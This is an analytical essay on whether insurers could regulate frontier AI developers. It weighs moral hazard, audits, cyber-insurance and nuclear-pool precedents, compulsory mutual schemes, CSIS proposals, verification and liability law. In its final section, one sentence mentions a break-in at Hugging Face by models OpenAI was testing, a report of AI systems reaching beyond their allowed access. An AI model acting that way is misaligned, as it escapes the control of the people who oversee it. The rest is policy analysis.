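Trout argues that an insurer's checks on a company can outweigh the moral hazard of insuring it only if the company was taking too little care beforehand. A company that knew its risks and expected to pay for all the harm it caused would already take every precaution worth its cost.

In an invented example, a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. A safeguard costing $8 million a year would halve that chance, saving $10 million a year in expected damages. A well-informed developer without insurance buys the safeguard. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the developer drops the safeguard, because the insurer now gets the saving. If the insurer can check for the safeguard and takes $10 million off the premium of anyone who has it, the developer keeps it and is as careful as it would be without insurance.

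The result changes if the founders are certain that no accident will happen. In that case they buy the safeguard only if they are insured, because the insurance discount is worth more than the safeguard costs. But such founders would see no reason to buy insurance, which is largely why Trout thinks the law should require it.

Trout sees many problems among frontier developers that insurers could correct. These include the race for customers, overconfident founders, and many developers each deciding alone whether a system is safe to release. Even if they all mean well, the one that most underestimates the danger will go ahead. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, or at least to pay for the emergency response. Insurers are not in the race, and regulators make them prepare for rare disasters. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the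 worst year in two hundred.

Trout expects the largest gains from preventing rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When a chatbot invents facts, customers complain and rivals benefit, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. Customers are much less likely to leave over a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The research he reviews on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for frequent, small pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare, serious accidents such as leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

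### Prices, deductibles, audits and refusal

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.3 to 3 percent for ordinary technology errors and omissions cover. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026.

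Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He concludes that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. The same reasoning counts against relying on premiums, since executives who would ignore an $80 billion reserve would hardly notice a $200 million premium. Premiums might still restrain smaller developers.

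Deductibles would add even less. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have argued that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance, and frontier developers already bear nearly all of their large losses themselves.

Audits are more promising. A study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer, even though they were already safer than average. AI is also easier to audit than most dangerous technologies, because an insurer can cheaply test a running system by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor.

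The insurer needs access to the model, though. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to approved users. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers unable to judge frontier models. An insurer could make access a condition of cover. AIUC already does something similar on a small scale. It insures only companies whose AI agents meet its standard, and outside evaluators check them every quarter.

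Audits matter little unless the insurer can act on a bad result. It can refuse to renew, or refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the conditions. Refusing a claim is a poor punishment when the company cannot pay its victims itself, because they then go without compensation. Refusing to renew works only if the customer needs the policy, and the richest developers can do without cover against large AI losses.

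### The record of cyber insurers

Abraham and Schwarcz made the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Competition gives insurers less reason to invest in prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing may win that customer by charging a lower premium for the reduced risk. Insurers may also find it cheaper to help customers avoid blame than avoid accidents. Other research that Trout cites found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how not to be sued.

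*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) applies this pessimism to AI, drawing on the record of cyber insurance. As CSIS summarizes the study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose in court, but also less likely to learn how the attackers got in.

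An insurer worried about lawsuits might prefer that a frontier developer test less or write less down, because a plaintiff could use the developer's own safety tests to show that it knew about a danger. This would be especially harmful in AI, where those tests are often the best evidence of what a model might do.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this but argues that cyber insurers have improved. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have broadly agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits nervous insurers with making the second proof of identity standard.

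Trout's figures show that cyber insurance is profitable. Even in 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, American insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their cyber premiums in claims. But an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst disasters, without preventing any break-ins. Showing that insurers made companies safer would require comparing similar companies with and without the insurers' requirements, and neither side of the argument offers such a comparison. The requirements may well have helped, but software suppliers and regulators were pushing for the same protections.

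### Insurers and police departments

Trout observes that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. One of his examples is John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). Most American police departments are small, and their towns buy liability insurance or join a pool in which local governments insure one another. Rappaport, a law professor, interviewed people in the insurance industry and others who deal with it, and found that insurers got departments to change their written rules on the use of force and strip searches, retrain officers, and fire some of them.

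Insurers can back these demands with a serious threat, which is to withdraw cover. Maywood, a small city in California, disbanded its police force in 2010 after losing its insurance. Rappaport's interviews are good evidence that insurers make demands and that departments often comply. They are much weaker evidence of how many injuries this prevented, because departments that accept an insurer's advice may differ in other ways from those that don't.

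Insurers have less leverage over organizations large enough to pay their own claims. New York City pays most claims against its police from its own budget, so no insurer can threaten to close the department. In this respect, the largest frontier developers are more like New York than Maywood.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build nuclear reactors without insurance, and private insurers would not offer enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor operators to carry insurance, capped their total liability and promised government money above the private cover. Insurers pooled their capacity to supply the policies through a body now called American Nuclear Insurers. Since 1975, operators have also had to contribute after a serious accident at any operator's reactor.

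The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it judges less safe. Its ratings agree reasonably well with the government's inspection reports. A 1981 study worked out from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The estimate in the leading government report was once in 20,000. In 1992 a review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This record is the best evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger with few past cases, and it weakens the objection that nobody can insure frontier AI without decades of claims.

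The nuclear industry's record does not show that insurance prevented accidents. The Three Mile Island plant already had cover from an insurance pool when it partially melted down in 1979. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and pressures weak managers, only after the accident. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the institute. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent, according to Trout. But the institute had help from a federal regulator that could close a plant, and it once got an operator's top executives removed by passing damaging information to that regulator. Nobody has separated the effects of the insurers, the institute and the regulator.

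American utilities also had little to lose by helping one another, because most sold electricity in separate territories. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and sharing a safety technique can reveal how a model works. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn it, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months.

### A narrow compulsory scheme

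Trout compares two ways of requiring insurance. He expects the first to achieve little.

| | Weak requirement | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Allowed exclusions | Many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
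| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a company's own captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Under the weak version, several insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The richest companies would use pure captives, which insure only their owners. A pure captive can collect premiums and demand audits, but the company it is supposed to check controls it.

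The narrow version has the opposite problem. Trout thinks that few insurers would sell much more than $500 million of such cover to one developer, so a $2 billion requirement might stop frontier development altogether. He regards that as a failure because he wants AI to go ahead safely. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they do not, make insurers provide the cover jointly, as they do for reactors. He prefers the mutual because its members would get unspent premiums back, could lend it their engineers and would have votes on its board, which would give a developer worried about a reckless rival a formal way to object. A single insurer could also pay for safety research without its competitors benefiting.

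The mutual's members would be a few fierce competitors, who might use its rules against one another or quietly agree on rules that suit them all. Trout sees a related danger in any insurer with a monopoly. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping standards low. He would deal with this by making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent.

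The mutual would also find it hard to refuse a member. American insurers' partial exemption from antitrust law does not cover boycotts, so Trout accepts that the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need a written standard and proof that the developer had failed to meet it. The insurance would be valuable mostly because it would force someone to write that standard, employ people who could apply it, and pay if those people misjudged a developer.

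CSIS also objects that, while a reactor accident happens at a known place and a government can easily certify it, one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. A scheme for AI would have to define in advance which of these losses count as one catastrophe.

### Proposals to expand cover

Gregory Allen, who wrote the September 2026 CSIS report, is mainly worried that American businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it. State regulators have approved most insurers' requests to exclude AI, and Allen describes the result as regulating "by withdrawal". Insurers take cover away without telling customers what they could do to get it back. He makes four proposals:

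1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would collect reports of AI incidents, so that insurers could estimate how often losses occur. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and a new law would make them report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. State insurance regulators would work with federal agencies on how broad AI exclusions should be, and would make insurers declare whether each kind of policy covers AI.
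3. Congress would prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses, with the government paying only after developers, insurers and an industry fund had paid their shares.
4. Governments would license independent organizations to verify AI systems against published standards, and insurers could rely on the results.

The backstop would resemble the nuclear scheme. CSIS cites a July 2026 report in which AIUC, insurers and others suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. A government that promises to pay for the worst disasters also creates moral hazard, unless it charges for the promise or sets conditions. Allen's layers reduce this problem but don't remove it.

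Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, doubt that insurers need this much help. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop by itself. Allen replies that his proposals would speed this up, and that an unneeded backstop would cost nothing. But an unneeded backstop could still do harm, because developers might take more risks if they expected the government to pay.

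Verification is the part of the plan most likely to change how frontier developers behave. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Allen answers that governments would license the verifiers and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Neither safeguard stops a verifier from being lenient to win the next contract. An insurer has more reason to be strict if it covers enough of the loss, because its own money is at stake.

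### Laws, bills and the developers' views

Lawmakers have so far preferred audits to mandatory insurance. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require the largest frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and report every six months. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits, and Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027. CSIS describes no bill that would require developers to insure against the harm their models cause.

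The closest American examples concern cars. Massachusetts required drivers to have liability insurance from 1927, and nearly every state followed. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or proof of their own wealth. This rule resembles Trout's weak version, because a rich company can satisfy it without any outsider examining its technology.

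Developers have shown some interest in better insurance. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the 37 people who co-wrote the July report, which also called for a voluntary incident database. Their participation does not commit either company to buying more cover or accepting an insurer's conditions.

Anthropic's recent proposals rely more on government. In November 2026, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company had delayed training its next model and wanted mandatory checks on AI. That month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed outside testing and a government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Sellers suggested that liability may matter most to insurers. Tests would give them some of the evidence they lack, but liability law determines how much they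 could have to pay, and so how much they would gain by preventing an accident.

Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to a group advising California on frontier AI that a company gains little by insuring against harm it will not have to pay for, and that its insurer gains little by preventing that harm. California's SB 53 does not help much because it limits penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. An earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have relied more on liability. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

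Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance. If stricter liability made companies pay for every injury, customers would pay twice for much of the same protection, because companies would raise their prices. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, because most people have no private insurance that would make up for a catastrophe on the scale Trout has in mind.

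For the largest disasters, neither damages nor insurance deters developers much. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two. The article proposes punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish a company. Courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents, while the developer could still pay.

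### Influence and approval

An insurer that refuses to cover a developer avoids complicity but loses its influence, as the insurers that withdrew from coal did. Riedenstein thinks withdrawal can still do some good, because businesses that lose AI cover will want safer systems and better records. This requires insurers to explain what would make them offer cover again, which they generally don't do in today's exclusions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore urges insurers to replace exclusions with requirements.

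The same article describes how insurance can make matters worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated securities they did not understand, which raised the securities' credit standing and helped to sell them around the world. Similarly, a hospital that would hesitate to use a new frontier model might accept it because an insurer had approved the developer, even if the insurer had checked very little. Trout and colleagues count this reassurance as a benefit, since smaller AI companies already buy insurance to win business customers, but it is a benefit only if the insurer's checks are good.

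Governments may want insurance more for the reassurance it offers than for the checks it places on developers. In March 2026 China told its insurers to support AI and other priority technologies so that companies would adopt them faster, according to CSIS. Allen also presents insurance partly as a way for the United States to compete with China. An insurer under such pressure would find it hard to tell a leading developer to stop.

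The richest developers gain more from an insurer's approval than from the money it would pay out. A $2 billion policy equals about 1.5 percent of the cash Anthropic held before its listing, so the insurance would hardly make the company more reckless, but the insurer's endorsement could help it sell to cautious customers everywhere. An insurer can limit this effect by publishing what it did and did not test, and by covering only the models it has examined.

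An insurer gains influence when the customer cannot operate without it. In 2012, sanctions cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Trout's scheme would give the mutual similar power over a frontier developer, but the government would have to let the mutual use it. A government eager for AI might instead allow developers to use a captive insurer, or supply the cover itself. The mutual would then probably settle for conditions that developers could accept without much delay, such as prompt incident reports, outside tests and secure test environments. The break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing suggests that these conditions would still be useful.

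Insurers could try a modest condition of cover without any new law. Anthropic's directors need liability insurance more than the company does. Their insurer could offer better terms if the board received every serious incident report and the results of outside tests. A developer would have little reason to refuse, and the insurer would learn something about the company before the next renewal.
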